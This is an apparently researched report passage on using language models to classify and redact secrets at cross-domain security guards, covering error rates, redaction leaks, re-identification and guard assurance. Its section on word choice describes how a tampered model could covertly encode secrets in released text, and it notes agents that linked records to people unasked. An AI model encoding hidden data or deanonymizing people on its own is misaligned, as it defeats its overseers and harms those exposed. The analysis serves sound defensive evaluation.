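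The same study also fine-tuned three generative language models, the kind that chatbots use, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The best was 64.48 per cent accurate on the leaked cables. Answering "Unclassified" every time would have scored about 59 per cent. These were small, compressed models from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the larger models available now.

Few of these studies include Top Secret documents. One that does is Gelbard and Hamilton's *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (September 2025), from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a research centre that works for the Pentagon. It tested several models on declassified government documents. DeBERTa caught over 70 per cent of the Top Secret ones. It may have labelled some of the rest Secret, which would still keep them off an unclassified network. Older methods were about as accurate overall but caught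 fewer Top Secret documents, which are rare in the data.

Gelbard and Hamilton also report a macro F1 of 0.75. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only when both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. It is a better summary than accuracy, but it weights leaks and false holds equally, which a guard's owner would not do. Gelbard and Hamilton caution that they had little training data and that some of the human labels may be wrong.

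### Experiments with generative models

The published test that comes closest to having a generative model apply a classification guide uses a different kind of sensitive text, the advice that officials give before a decision. American freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold this advice under the deliberative process privilege. In *To Redact, or not to Redact?*, Larooij and Graus (2026) asked models to find such advice in 4,502 sentences from the files of two Clinton White House officials. Earlier annotators had marked 29 per cent of the sentences as deliberative.

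The researchers' main model was Qwen3.5 9B, which can run on a single graphics card and so would be practical on the high side. When they simply asked whether a sentence was deliberative, the model caught 45.8 per cent of the deliberative sentences. They then had it work through the legal test step by step and showed it five examples of sentences it tended to get wrong. Recall rose to 80 per cent, but precision fell to 54 per cent, and the model wrongly flagged about 27 per cent of the non-deliberative sentences.

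Prompting had a large effect, and not always the expected one. Recall fell to 40 per cent when the model's answer was put to a vote, in which a second copy saw the first copy's answer and a third broke ties. Recall for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, was 80.8 per cent with the plain question but only 65.4 per cent with examples added. An evaluator would therefore have to test each model together with its prompt, and test again after changing either.

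*Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (Dobrovolskyi, 2026) reports the lowest error rates of any of these experiments. It introduces TorchSight, a scanner built on a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5 that was fine-tuned to sort documents into seven categories, such as confidential, medical, financial and safe. TorchSight put 95.0 per cent of 1,000 test documents in the right category. Four commercial models from 2025 scored between 75.4 and 79.9 per cent with the same prompt, which had not been adapted to them. They also falsely flagged between 22 and 63 per cent of the safe documents, compared with 2 per cent for TorchSight. TorchSight marked about 7 of the 750 documents in the other categories as safe, a miss rate of roughly 1 per cent, calculated from the published precision and recall.

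However, this is weak evidence about military secrets. All 100 confidential documents in the test were synthetic, because real classified text is unpublished. The examples that define the category include Top Secret markings, so the model may have got some of its perfect score on these documents by recognising labels. TorchSight also scored 93.8 per cent on 500 documents from public collections, but none of those belonged to the confidential category. Just over half of its training data was synthetic, so it may do better on synthetic secrets than on real ones.

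### How reliable the human labels are

All these rates treat a human decision as the right answer, but those decisions are sometimes wrong. TorchSight's output differed from the label on 25 of 200 sampled documents, and two human reviewers who re-examined them found the label wrong in 15. People misreading their own guidance also affected the State Department's second check. Charlston wrote that many of the cables the model was unsure about were ambiguous ones on which experts "may reach conflicting results", and that the project was drawing attention to human inconsistencies and errors.

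How often trained officials disagree about classified text is harder to establish. In 2016 Souza and colleagues complained that the United States had spent over $16 billion in a year on protecting classified information, yet they knew of no controlled experiment on whether officials agree about what to classify. Among their own classifiers' errors, they found many cables that seemed to be marked too high or too low. Larooij and Graus note that in earlier work on deliberative advice, a classifier's performance fluctuated when its training documents came from a different official or reviewer. One possible reason is that reviewers apply the same rule differently.

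Dobrovolskyi's two reviewers agreed on 197 of the 200 documents. But telling a medical record from a phishing email is much easier than telling Confidential from Secret, so that result probably overstates how often classification reviewers would agree.

Errors in the labels can distort a comparison in either direction. If 5 per cent of the labels in a test are wrong, a perfect model will score 95 per cent. A model trained on the same reviewers' decisions may learn their mistakes and score too high. We can't tell whether a model that misses 13 per cent of sensitive items would be worse than the reviewers it assists unless we measure how many they miss in the same text. An agency could find out by having two people review each item separately, without seeing a model's suggestion, and having a panel of senior officials settle the disagreements. It could then score both the model and the reviewers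 against the resulting labels.

### What the rates mean for a day's traffic

Suppose a guard handles 100,000 items a day, of which 500 (0.5 per cent) are sensitive. Suppose also that a model catches 99 per cent of the sensitive items and wrongly holds 1 per cent of the rest, which are better rates than almost any in the experiments above. The model would catch 495 sensitive items and let 5 through. It would also hold 995 of the 99,500 releasable items, so only about a third of its 1,490 holds would be correct.

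In general, if *p* is the share of items that are sensitive, *r* the recall and *f* the false-hold rate, the share of holds that are correct is

*pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is very small, the second term in the denominator dominates unless *f* is very small too. Most holds will then be false, even if the model is good, because harmless items are so much more common.

The model in this example is 99.0 per cent accurate. A guard that released everything would be 99.5 per cent accurate but would leak all 500 sensitive items. An official could truthfully report that 99.995 per cent of the model's releases were correct, the kind of figure Charlston gave for the cables, even though the guard would leak more than 1,800 sensitive items a year.

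The next table applies the error rates from several experiments to the same traffic. None of the experiments used traffic from a guard, so the results are only illustrations. The Larooij and Graus rates are for single sentences, and the Dobrovolskyi rates come from a test that also counted credentials, personal data and malicious files as sensitive.

| Source of the rates | Miss rate | False-hold rate | Leaks a day | False holds a day | Correct share of holds |
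|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed model | 1% | 1% | 5 | 995 | 33% |
| Dobrovolskyi, TorchSight | 0.9% | 2% | 5 | 1,990 | 20% |
| Souza and colleagues, combined classifiers | 10% | 11% | 50 | 10,900 | 4% |
| Zainab and colleagues, BERT | 13% | 8% | 67 | 8,000 | 5% |
| Larooij and Graus, Qwen3.5 9B with its best prompt | 20% | 27% | 100 | 27,000 | 1% |

People have to read the items that a model holds. At five minutes each, the 1,490 holds in the first row would take about 124 hours, or a full working day for about 16 reviewers. BERT's rates would require nearly 90 reviewers. An operator can usually lower the miss rate by making the model hold more, but reviewers then have more to read. The State Department chose cautious thresholds for its 1997 test and left 36 per cent of the cables to people. The same share on this guard would be 36,000 items a day.

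The leaks may also be less random than they appear in the table. A model that misclassifies one report about a new sensor will probably misclassify others that describe it similarly. Five leaks a day could then all concern the same programme, and an adversary could learn more from them than from five unrelated leaks.

### What the datasets leave out

The documents in these experiments differ from a guard's traffic partly because of how they became public. Gelbard and Hamilton used a collection that Bass, Albanese and Zampieri built in *DISC*. Bass and colleagues started with 2,459 scanned documents about American policy towards Afghanistan, China and the Philippines, and left out any with passages blacked out because a government still wanted to protect them. The cables from the 1970s have a similar gap, because officials had withdrawn the text of more than 410,000 of them, many to protect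 personal privacy. None of the cables are Top Secret.

Officials do not select which documents are leaked, but leaked documents have other biases. Souza and colleagues cite an estimate that the 251,000 cables published by WikiLeaks were only 5 to 6 per cent of those the State Department produced between 2005 and 2010. They doubted that the sample was random, because it mentioned the Wrangel Islands more often than Russia. The cables have also been on the internet for years, so a language model may have been trained on them and on news stories about them. It would not have this advantage with a newly written report.

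Most of the labels apply to whole documents. An analyst at a guard needs to know about a paragraph, and sometimes about paragraphs in combination. Bass and colleagues express the difficulty as an inequality. If *L*(*d*) is the correct level for a document *d* and *L*(*p*) the level of a paragraph *p* within it, then

*L*(*d*) ≥ max *L*(*p*).

A document's classification level is higher than that of any of its paragraphs when the paragraphs form a compilation as described in Executive Order 13526. A compilation can also span several documents, and a model that judges one item at a time cannot detect it. None of the experiments measured how often models miss such compilations.

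None of the experiments on classified documents gave the model a security classification guide, either. Gelbard and Hamilton recommend doing so in future work. Without a guide, a model has to infer from old examples what kinds of text officials tended to classify. It might learn that reports about disarmament talks are often Secret, but it could not learn from those examples that a particular aircraft can detect mines through cloud, or that its owners decided last month to protect that fact. To the model, "Seen from the air at 04:10, through heavy cloud" would look much like an ordinary weather observation. The right classification can also change from one week to the next, for instance after a government announces that it has the aircraft.

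The people who wrote these documents were not trying to get them past a model either. A disloyal sender could try to do so by altering individual characters. Sariçiçek and Dener describe an earlier experiment in which researchers did this to confidential documents, and the accuracy of one neural network fell from close to 99.5 per cent to 55 per cent.

None of these studies tested the most capable language models of late 2026, which may well do better than the models that were tested. To measure the newer models' miss rate on operational secrets, an agency's own experts would first have to agree on the right answer for each item. The agency would then have to run the models on the high side, on recent traffic and with the current classification guide.

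## Redaction by a language model and what it can leave behind

Redaction lets an agency send a warning to the low side without the secret beside it. Suppose paragraph seven of the analyst's report had read: "The militia mined the north bridge overnight. Seen from the air at 04:10, through heavy cloud. Drivers should use the ford." If the classification guide protects the aircraft's ability to find mines through cloud, the middle sentence has to go, and the other two should reach the coalition.

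### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

To redact a sentence, a model can mark it for deletion, replace it with vaguer words, or rewrite the whole paragraph. These methods differ most in what anyone can check afterwards.

If the model only marks text for deletion, an ordinary program can cut the marked words and put a standard placeholder in the gap. The coalition then reads: "The militia mined the north bridge overnight. [Removed] Drivers should use the ford." Another simple program can confirm that every remaining word comes from the source, in the same order, which proves that the model added nothing. A reviewer still has to decide whether the model marked enough.

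If the model replaces the sentence with "Seen early this morning", a program can confirm that the rest of the paragraph is unchanged and list each substitution beside the words it replaced. Someone then has to judge whether each new phrase is true and vague enough.

A full rewrite might read: "Militia fighters have mined the north bridge, so drivers should cross at the ford." This is smoother and doesn't reveal that anything is missing. But no mechanical comparison can establish that a paraphrase means the same as the source minus the secret, so the reviewer has to check whether the secret survived in new words and whether the model added claims. If the model had written that the ford was clear of mines, which the analyst never said, a driver might rely on it.

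Language models sometimes add unsupported claims when they redact a text. In *RedacBench*, Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) extracted 4,460 statements from texts that GPT-4.1 had rewritten to remove sensitive information. The original texts did not support 150 of these statements (3.36 per cent). In some cases the model had simply changed a name.

### How much models remove

Jeon and colleagues also measured how much sensitive information survives. They collected 514 student essays, Enron emails and emails from Hillary Clinton's time as secretary of state, and wrote 187 security policies for them. They broke each text into the smallest facts that a reader could infer from it, 8,053 in all, and recorded which policies each fact violated. For example, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one fact might be that the writer works there.

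Eleven models from 2025 redacted the texts under these policies. Masking individual words and phrases removed only 36 to 52 per cent of the sensitive facts and preserved 73 to 85 per cent of the harmless ones. One round of rewriting removed 47 to 72 per cent of the sensitive facts. The best result came from GPT-5-mini after two rounds of rewriting, which removed 80.9 per cent of the sensitive facts but preserved only 37.6 per cent of the harmless ones.

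This doesn't show that rewriting is safer than deletion, because the masking method looked for keywords, and a model that deleted whole sentences would presumably have removed more. The scores also depend on another model, GPT-4.1-mini, which judged whether each fact could still be inferred. In a check against known answers, it wrongly rejected 1.45 per cent of true facts and wrongly accepted 2.62 per cent of facts whose supporting text had been removed.

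*RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for redacting personal information, reports more favourable results. It had 35 models mark text for removal in 200 documents. The score is roughly the share of compulsory redactions that a model covers, reduced by penalties for removing harmless text and for imprecise boundaries. The most capable models averaged 0.71 out of 1. On 48 of the documents they averaged 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 for human volunteers.

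But the score is a poor measure of the redactions that matter most at a guard. Brynjólfsson and colleagues separated items that nobody should share, such as passwords, from items whose sensitivity depends on context. The time of an aerial sighting is context-dependent. In most documents, a model loses no points for leaving context-dependent items in place, because people disagree about them. The benchmark's 85 volunteers matched the intended answer on 89.4 per cent of the compulsory redactions but only 47.7 per cent of the context-dependent ones. A classification guide should reduce the disagreement, though it cannot cover every sentence.

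Some researchers test a redaction by asking a second model to restore the missing words. *Domain Agnostic Text Redaction from Natural Language Rules using Instruction Tuning* (2026) measures the share of removed words that the second model reproduces exactly, and treats a share near zero as success. This definition of recovery is too strict for classified text, because a reader who guesses "detected by radar" where the analyst wrote "seen from the air, through heavy cloud" has recovered the secret without matching the words.

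### What stays in the file

Even if a model chooses the right words to redact, the file may still contain them, because some tools redact a PDF by drawing a black rectangle over the text and leaving the text underneath.

In December 2025, the US Justice Department published hundreds of thousands of documents about the financier Jeffrey Epstein. Readers discovered that they could read blacked-out passages in one court filing by copying them into a new document. Cohen reported in *Botched Epstein redactions trace back to Virgin Islands' 2020 civil racketeering case* that CNN had verified the fault. The Virgin Islands attorney general's office had made the error when it filed the document in 2021. The hidden text was still there when lawyers attached the filing to another case in 2022 and when the Justice Department posted it three years later.

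A redacting model that received only an image of each page could miss text covered by rectangles, because that text would not appear in the image. If the model received the extracted text instead, it would have the words but might have no sign that anyone had tried to hide them.

Properly deleted text can also leave traces. In most fonts an *m* is wider than an *i*, so the width of a gap rules out many of the words that might have filled it. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) reports a more precise leak in PDFs made with Microsoft Word. The letter widths Word uses for layout differ slightly from those in the PDF's font. Word adds up these differences along each line and shifts a letter whenever the total grows large enough. If someone removes a name after saving the PDF, the remaining letters may still sit in positions that depended on the name. An attacker can try each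 name on a list and see which ones reproduce the spacing.

Bland and colleagues measured the leak in bits. Each bit of information halves the number of candidates, and a typical Word PDF leaked about 13 bits about a deleted surname, enough to pick one person out of some 8,000. Of the eleven popular redaction tools they examined, two left the full text in the file, and the others removed it but preserved at least some information about its width. Converting the pages to images made the attack harder but still possible. In public documents, mostly from American courts and agencies, they found over 6,000 redactions with the text still underneath and more than 300 whose spacing made them vulnerable.

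Files also carry metadata, such as the author's name and the software that produced them. *Exploitation and Sanitization of Hidden Data in PDF Files* (Adhatarao, 2021) covers 39,664 PDFs published by 75 security agencies in 47 countries. Only seven of the agencies had sanitised any of their files, and 65 per cent of the sanitised files still contained sensitive information.

The NSA has advised officials to avoid most of these problems by changing the text before they make the final file. Route Fifty's *In wake of TSA breach, a refresher on redacting PDFs* (2009) lists the agency's recommendations, which include deleting sensitive text rather than blacking it out, and then pasting the edited text into a new document. Converting a Word file to PDF is not enough because it does not remove all the metadata, as the Federation of American Scientists noted, citing NSA guidance.

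A language model that returns plain text fits this advice well. An ordinary program can put the text in a new file, replace each deleted passage with a fixed-length marker, and discard the original layout. A guard that rebuilds a PDF while preserving its appearance might also preserve the spacing.

### What readers can infer from the rest

A clean file can still reveal what the redactor removed. The Independent's *Epstein files reveal sensitive private information despite redaction efforts* describes a caption saying that a nativity scene showed "Jesus, Mary and" a third person, whose name the Justice Department had apparently blacked out. Readers can infer from the context that the name was Joseph.

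Classified text is rarely that easy to complete, but what remains can still reveal what was removed. After the middle sentence is removed, the coalition's copy of paragraph seven still says that the militia mined the bridge overnight. If the warning goes out at 05:00, after cloud has covered the valley all night, and the militia knows that no patrol came near, it could reasonably suspect an aircraft with radar. The analyst could remove "overnight", but the time of the warning would still give a clue, and delaying the warning would endanger the drivers.

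How much a reader can infer from a redacted document depends on what the reader already knows. Charpentier and Lison (2025) tested this in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, using a program that searched background documents for clues and a language model that filled in the masked text. On Wikipedia biographies, the model restored 6 per cent of the masked passages exactly with no background documents, about 8 per cent with the rest of Wikipedia, and nearly 10 per cent when the other biographies were added. The figure rose to 80 per cent only when the collection included the original, unmasked biography. General legal background helped more on European court rulings, raising the share from about 1 to 11 per cent.

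The gaps left by redaction can help an attacker by showing where to guess. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that, in a trial with 100 queries, a model recovered 1.53 per cent of the values hidden behind visible placeholders and none of those replaced with false but plausible values. The placeholders revealed little in that trial, whereas a false value in a military warning could be dangerous.

Models are much better at identifying a person from the text as a whole when they can search the web. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 synthetic interviews from public information about real people and removed their names and other direct identifiers. They told language models to identify each interviewee, allowing up to ten web searches in most set-ups. The five best set-ups each identified 47 to 48 per cent of the interviewees. Without searching, three models identified between 15 and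 28 per cent from what they had learned in training.

Wen and Li next compared several ways of protecting 143 of the interviews. They chose only interviews that at least one of twelve set-ups had already identified, so the identification rates before protection were high.

| Treatment | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| No further treatment | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask named entities, such as people and places | 0.42% | 62.0% |
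| Mask named entities, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Paraphrase passages marked as identifying | 0.91% | 48.4% |
| Delete passages marked as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace identifying details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking named entities is the usual automatic method, but at least one attacker still identified 85.3 per cent of the interviewees afterwards. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job described together with a project and its dates. A small model trained on earlier successful attacks was better at finding these phrases. Deleting the marked phrases protected more people than paraphrasing them, but removed more text. False details gave about the same protection as deletion, but several attackers noticed the contradictions, dismissed them as transcription errors and kept their original answers.

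*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) describes another design, AURA, which performed much better. A model with web search first lists the details that could identify the speaker. A model then rewrites the text repeatedly until it can no longer infer those details, and AURA compares the result with the original to find which passages had to change. It generates several replacements for those passages only, and selects a version by testing first for privacy and then for usefulness.

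Li and colleagues tested AURA on 53 real interviews whose speakers an attack had already identified. Depending on the attacking model, 26 to 40 speakers remained identifiable after conventional masking, 10 to 12 after an earlier model-based method, and 0 to 7 after AURA. The AURA versions preserved 72 to 76 per cent of the information the researchers wanted to keep. This is good evidence that a model can redact better if it also tries to break the redaction, but the test covered only three attacking models, and a newer one might find clues they missed.

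### Assembling a secret from several releases

A secret can leak when its parts cross separately, even if each item is redacted well. Suppose the coalition receives three items in a week. The first is a report that someone saw mines on the north bridge from the air at 04:10, the second gives the valley's hourly cloud cover, and the third lists the aircraft that flew that night. Each might pass review, but a reader who has all three can work out that a particular aircraft found the mines through cloud. To prevent this, a redactor would need to know what had already crossed, including items that other people had submitted.

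Redacting in pieces causes a similar problem within a single document. When Jeon and colleagues gave GPT-4.1-nano each text one sentence or short paragraph at a time, it removed 55.2 per cent of the sensitive facts, compared with 64.1 per cent when they gave it the whole text at once. In the piecemeal test, the model had access to earlier pieces but not later ones, and a later sentence sometimes showed why an earlier one was sensitive.

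Language models also make it cheaper to identify people from the details that redaction leaves behind. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) summarised the posts of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News and removed direct identifiers. An agent with web search correctly named 226 of them, or 67 per cent, and 90 per cent of the names it gave were right. The process cost between one and four dollars a person. The users had linked their accounts to their real names, so they were probably easier to identify than people who try to stay anonymous.

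In a separate experiment, Lermen and colleagues matched Hacker News accounts with LinkedIn profiles. At a setting where 99 per cent of the matches were correct, their method found 45.1 per cent of the true pairs, while an older statistical method found 0.1 per cent. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gap with structured data. Its agents recovered 79.2 per cent of identities from a sparse set of Netflix film ratings, against 56.0 per cent for a classical method. The agents sometimes linked records to people without being asked to identify anyone.

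### From personal data to classified facts

Most of these experiments concern people's identities, and their percentages do not apply to military secrets. An attacker looking for a name usually has a finite list of candidates and can check a guess against public pages. A radar's range may not appear on any public page, and a wrong guess may look as plausible as the right one. The people in these experiments also had unusually visible online histories. For these reasons, classified facts should be harder to recover than the identities were.

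Other differences favour the attacker. A foreign intelligence service has its own radar logs, intercepted messages and earlier leaks, which no web-search experiment includes, and it can spend months on one report. It may also be content with a partial answer, since learning that an aircraft can see through cloud is useful even without the name of the sensor. A privacy researcher can call a method successful if it protects most people, but that standard may be too low for a military programme, which one surviving fact may ruin.

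The rates in these studies do not carry over to a guard, but the mechanism should. After names and codewords are removed, an informed reader can still work out the missing fact from the descriptions, dates and relationships that remain. *RedacBench* is the closest of these studies to a guard's task, because it uses government emails and written policies, one of which covers military and diplomatic matters. But its policies are much broader than the entries in a security classification guide. A proper test would give the model a real classification guide and the attacker an adversary's background knowledge, and both would probably be classified.

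### Facts encoded in the choice of words

The leaks described so far are accidental. A component that chooses the words of its output can also deliberately encode a secret in them, in a way no reader would notice.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem. A customer runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it cannot pass the data to the program's owner. Blocking the program's access to files and messages is not enough, because the owner must still receive a bill, for example, and the program could encode the data in the amount. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and distinguished it from covert channels, such as changes in the computer's speed, which nobody intended to carry information.

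A redacted document has to cross the guard, and if a language model writes it, the model chooses what it contains. Suppose the model writes "overnight" to encode a 0 and "during the night" to encode a 1. The choice carries one bit. Both versions are true and fit for release, so a reviewer would have no reason to object to either.

If a component can produce *N* different acceptable outputs, one output can carry at most log₂ *N* bits. A 200-word summary with 100 free two-way choices has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, so it can carry 100 bits. The Earth's surface covers about 510 trillion square metres, and 2⁴⁹ is about 563 trillion, so 49 bits are enough to identify any one of them. An innocent-looking summary of the mined bridge that carries 100 bits could therefore give the locations of two hidden bases to within a metre.

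This is a limit on capacity, not evidence that models encode secrets this way. Someone would have to make the model encode the secret, perhaps by tampering with its training or planting instructions in a document, and someone on the low side would have to know the code. A reviewer who changed a few words would damage the message but not necessarily destroy it. Lampson observed that methods from information theory can send a message reliably through a noisy channel, and the simplest is to repeat each bit.

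Lampson's complete solution was to let the customer determine everything that goes into the bill. The equivalent at a guard would be a model that chooses none of the released words, which rules out rewriting. For customers who can accept some leakage, he also suggested a less demanding alternative, limiting how much the channel can carry. He wrote that if the form of bills is suitably restricted, a program can transmit only "a few bits or tens of bits" in each bill.

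A fixed form also limits how much information a model's output can carry. Suppose the model can only fill in five fields, such as type of hazard and urgency, and must choose one of eight values for each. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible forms, so each carries at most 15 bits, compared with 100 for the summary. But four forms together can carry 60 bits, which is enough for a position, and a guard that passed 1,000 forms a day could leak about 300 positions daily. The limit therefore has to apply to all the traffic over a period, not just to each item.

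Deletion also leaves a channel, which the mechanical comparison with the source would not detect. If a document contains 50 harmless words that the model could keep or remove, its choices can carry 50 bits. Even a model that could only hold or pass each of the report's ten paragraphs could convey up to ten bits.

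## Why guards are evaluated as deterministic, high-assurance filters

Before a guard can connect two classified networks, evaluators need evidence about how it will treat items it has never handled, including items designed to get past it. A good record on ordinary traffic provides only part of that evidence. Evaluators must also examine the guard itself until they have strong grounds to believe that each component does what its specification says and nothing else. Engineers call this high assurance. They also tend to say that a guard must be deterministic and that a language model cannot serve as a filter because it isn't, but this objection treats several properties as one, and a model can have one of them without the others.

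### Four meanings of "deterministic"

| Property | Meaning | A filter that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The same input always produces the same output | One that picks an item in every hundred at random for an extra human check |
| Predictability | An evaluator can tell in advance how the filter will treat an input nobody has tried | One that may change its answer when the sender moves a comma |
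| Conformity | The output matches a written specification for every input | A word-list filter that, through a programming error, skips the last line of each message |
| Analysability | People or tools can examine the filter and establish what it will do in all cases | One with so much code that nobody can check it all |

Repeatability does not make a filter secure and is not always necessary for security. The faulty word-list filter in the table is repeatable, but it misses a codeword in the last line every time. The filter with random checks is not repeatable, but evaluators could still accept it because they can show that no unlabelled item gets through, whichever items it picks.

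A deterministic filter gives the same answer for the same item every time, so a laboratory result also holds at the site, and an investigator can replay a leak. A sender also can't get a blocked item through by resubmitting it unchanged. If a nondeterministic filter released a secret paragraph on 2 per cent of attempts, a sender who submitted it 50 times would have a 64 per cent chance of getting it through at least once.

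Evaluators most need the filter to conform to its specification, because the specification states what the guard must never release. They cannot test every possible input, so they rely on analysis to cover the rest. Predictability largely follows from conformity, since anyone who knows the rule and knows that the filter obeys it can work out the result for a new item.

### The reference monitor

This way of thinking goes back to a panel the US Air Force commissioned in 1972. The Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one computer. Its existing defences kept outsiders out, but the panel worried that a malicious user with legitimate access could write programs to attack the system.

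*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's solution, the reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the user may do. The mechanism that performs this check must meet three requirements. It must be tamper-proof, because an attacker who can alter it can make it approve anything. The system must always invoke it, because any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, since otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

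Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, an operating system for Honeywell computers. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this protection was off while the operating system did work on the program's behalf, so the check was not always invoked. If the operating system itself is counted as the checker, then the checker had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely.

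For certification, the panel wanted designers to first prove that an abstract model of the system was secure, and then show that the system they had built corresponded to the model.

A reference monitor compares permissions without inspecting a document's contents. A guard's filters have to inspect those contents, which is harder, but the same three requirements recur in modern guidance. The Australian Signals Directorate calls for guards that protect themselves against attack, filters that nobody can bypass, and a design as simple as the task allows. It also advises resetting any filter that processes complex data between sessions, so that an attack hidden in one file cannot affect how the filter processes the next.

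### Raise the Bar and the laboratory

In the United States, the detailed requirements come from the Raise the Bar strategy, which Green Hills Software's *Raise the Bar* dates to 2018. The strategy covers the design, development, assessment and use of guards, including those that American companies sell abroad. The NSA keeps its library of standards on Intelink, the American government's restricted network, so the full requirements are not public. Adam reports that the NSA updates them every year to address new threats and newly found weaknesses.

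One public requirement, from NIST's catalogue and reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-4(27) Redundant/Independent Filtering Mechanisms*, calls for redundant and independent filters for each type of data. Independent filters use different code, different supporting libraries and separate processes. A guard might check each JPEG image with two filters built on different vendors' JPEG libraries. If each filter misses one malicious image in 100 and the misses are unrelated, only one in 10,000 will get past both. But if both rely on the same faulty library, the second may catch nothing that the first missed.

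Two language models with different developers and different software could meet the NIST definition, which covers code but not shared training data, and still fail on the same input. They may have learned from much of the same text, and both might mistake the sentence about the cloud for a weather report.

Redundant filters also help only if every item goes through all of them. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends that the release step verify the path each item took, for example by checking a signature from the program that directs items through the filters. A guard should also decrypt any encrypted data so that the filters can inspect it.

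Evaluators then test the whole guard in a laboratory. Adam describes several kinds of assessment. A full assessment covers every feature, even those the customer does not plan to use. A delta assessment covers all changes since the previous test, and a regression assessment covers repairs to faults that testers found. Rule sets are tested separately. The Air Force Research Laboratory's guard X-ARBITOR joined the approved list after "months of rigorous" laboratory assessment, according to AFRL's *X-ARBITOR*.

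### British, Canadian and Australian guidance

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) used to assess cross-domain products against 13 principles. According to UKAuthority's *NCSC publishes principles for cross domain security*, each principle described a protection against a particular type of attack. Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024) notes that organisations can also use the principles to guide the design, development and deployment of a cross-domain solution.

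In May 2026 the NCSC shifted the emphasis of its cross-domain security guidance to managing the risks in an organisation's data flows, which a single appliance between two networks cannot eliminate. *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) assumes attackers who can develop or obtain exploits for unreported flaws and combine several of them. Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* explains that data passes through a sequence of functions, each of which increases the confidence the receiving side can place in it. The older principles remain part of the NCSC's assurance process for the medium term.

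If a language model were added to a pipeline of this kind as one function among several, the confidence it added would depend on the evidence for it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Calculating robustness for boundary controls (ITSP.80.032)* sets requirements for both the strength of a mechanism, roughly how hard it is to defeat, and its assurance, the evidence that it works as intended. It aims for the same robustness in all the mechanisms that protect a given boundary. A language model may be a stronger detector of secrets in prose than a word list but have much less assurance.

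Existing guards don't fully meet the high-assurance ideal. The Australian Signals Directorate runs a programme for evaluating high-assurance equipment, but considers an entire cross-domain solution unlikely to go through it. The Directorate encourages owners to use evaluated components, such as data diodes, where they can. High assurance is harder to establish when the components and data are more complex.

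### Simple formats and complete parsing

The code that reads incoming files best illustrates why complexity does so much damage. Language-theoretic security treats the set of valid inputs to a program as a formal language with an exact grammar. A parser should check the whole input against that grammar before any other code acts on it. The simpler the grammar, the easier it is to show that the parser accepts every valid input and nothing else.

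*Best Practices for Secure Data Intake, Data Modeling, and Data Design*, by Bratus, presents lessons from SafeDocs, a programme on safe electronic documents run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In a typical fault, the outer section of a message declares a length of 100 bytes, but a section inside it declares 500. A carelessly written program reserves 100 bytes of memory, copies in 500 and overwrites whatever was stored next to them, which can let an attacker take control of the program. Each length is valid by itself, so a parser has to check them against each other.

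Bratus recommends that engineers write a machine-readable model of the format, down to the individual bits and including all such relationships, and generate the parser from it automatically. The parser should reject any input that deviates from the model. He advises against writing parsers by hand in high-assurance systems. He also advises against scanning a complex message for known bad sequences and "fixing" them, because whether a message is valid usually depends on all of it. He does not consider testing with many malformed inputs (fuzzing) a sufficient basis for trust.

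His argument is mainly about malicious input, but it also matters for secrets moving from high to low. An attacker who takes over the guard's parser may be able to switch off the filters behind it. A strict format also leaves fewer places for hidden text, which one program may read and another ignore if they interpret the file differently, as happened with the blacked-out court filing.

Many military messages suit this approach. A position report might consist of a time, a grid reference and one of 20 codes for the type of hazard. A guard can check each field and reject anything else, without having to interpret free text. Complex formats suit it less well, but approved guards handle them because users need to exchange ordinary documents. X-ARBITOR, for example, accepts Microsoft Office and PDF files.

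A parser can check that an ordinary paragraph in a valid file uses permitted characters and fits the space allowed, but no grammar separates English sentences that reveal a radar's range from those that do not. Nearly all the rules in a security classification guide are written in English. Bratus notes that even technical standards often give field sizes in exact tables but describe the relationships between fields in English, and that programmers tend to leave checking those relationships until too late.

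### Making a language model repeatable

A language model scores every possible next token. Operators usually make it choose the highest-scoring token each time, a setting called temperature zero, hoping to get the same answer to the same question. *CoRun* (2026) notes that in practice the answers can still differ, even when users fix all the settings that control random choice.

The differences come from rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions matters. If a typical program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server that runs a language model processes several requests together in a batch, and its processor may group the additions differently for batches of different sizes, which changes the token scores very slightly. If two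 tokens are almost tied, this can reverse their order, and everything the model writes afterwards may change.

In September 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, reported that language models give inconsistent answers mainly because batch sizes vary. Willison (2025) quotes its explanation that batch size depends on how busy the server is, and that the problem affects ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. A guard's decision on a paragraph could therefore depend on how many other items arrived in the same second.

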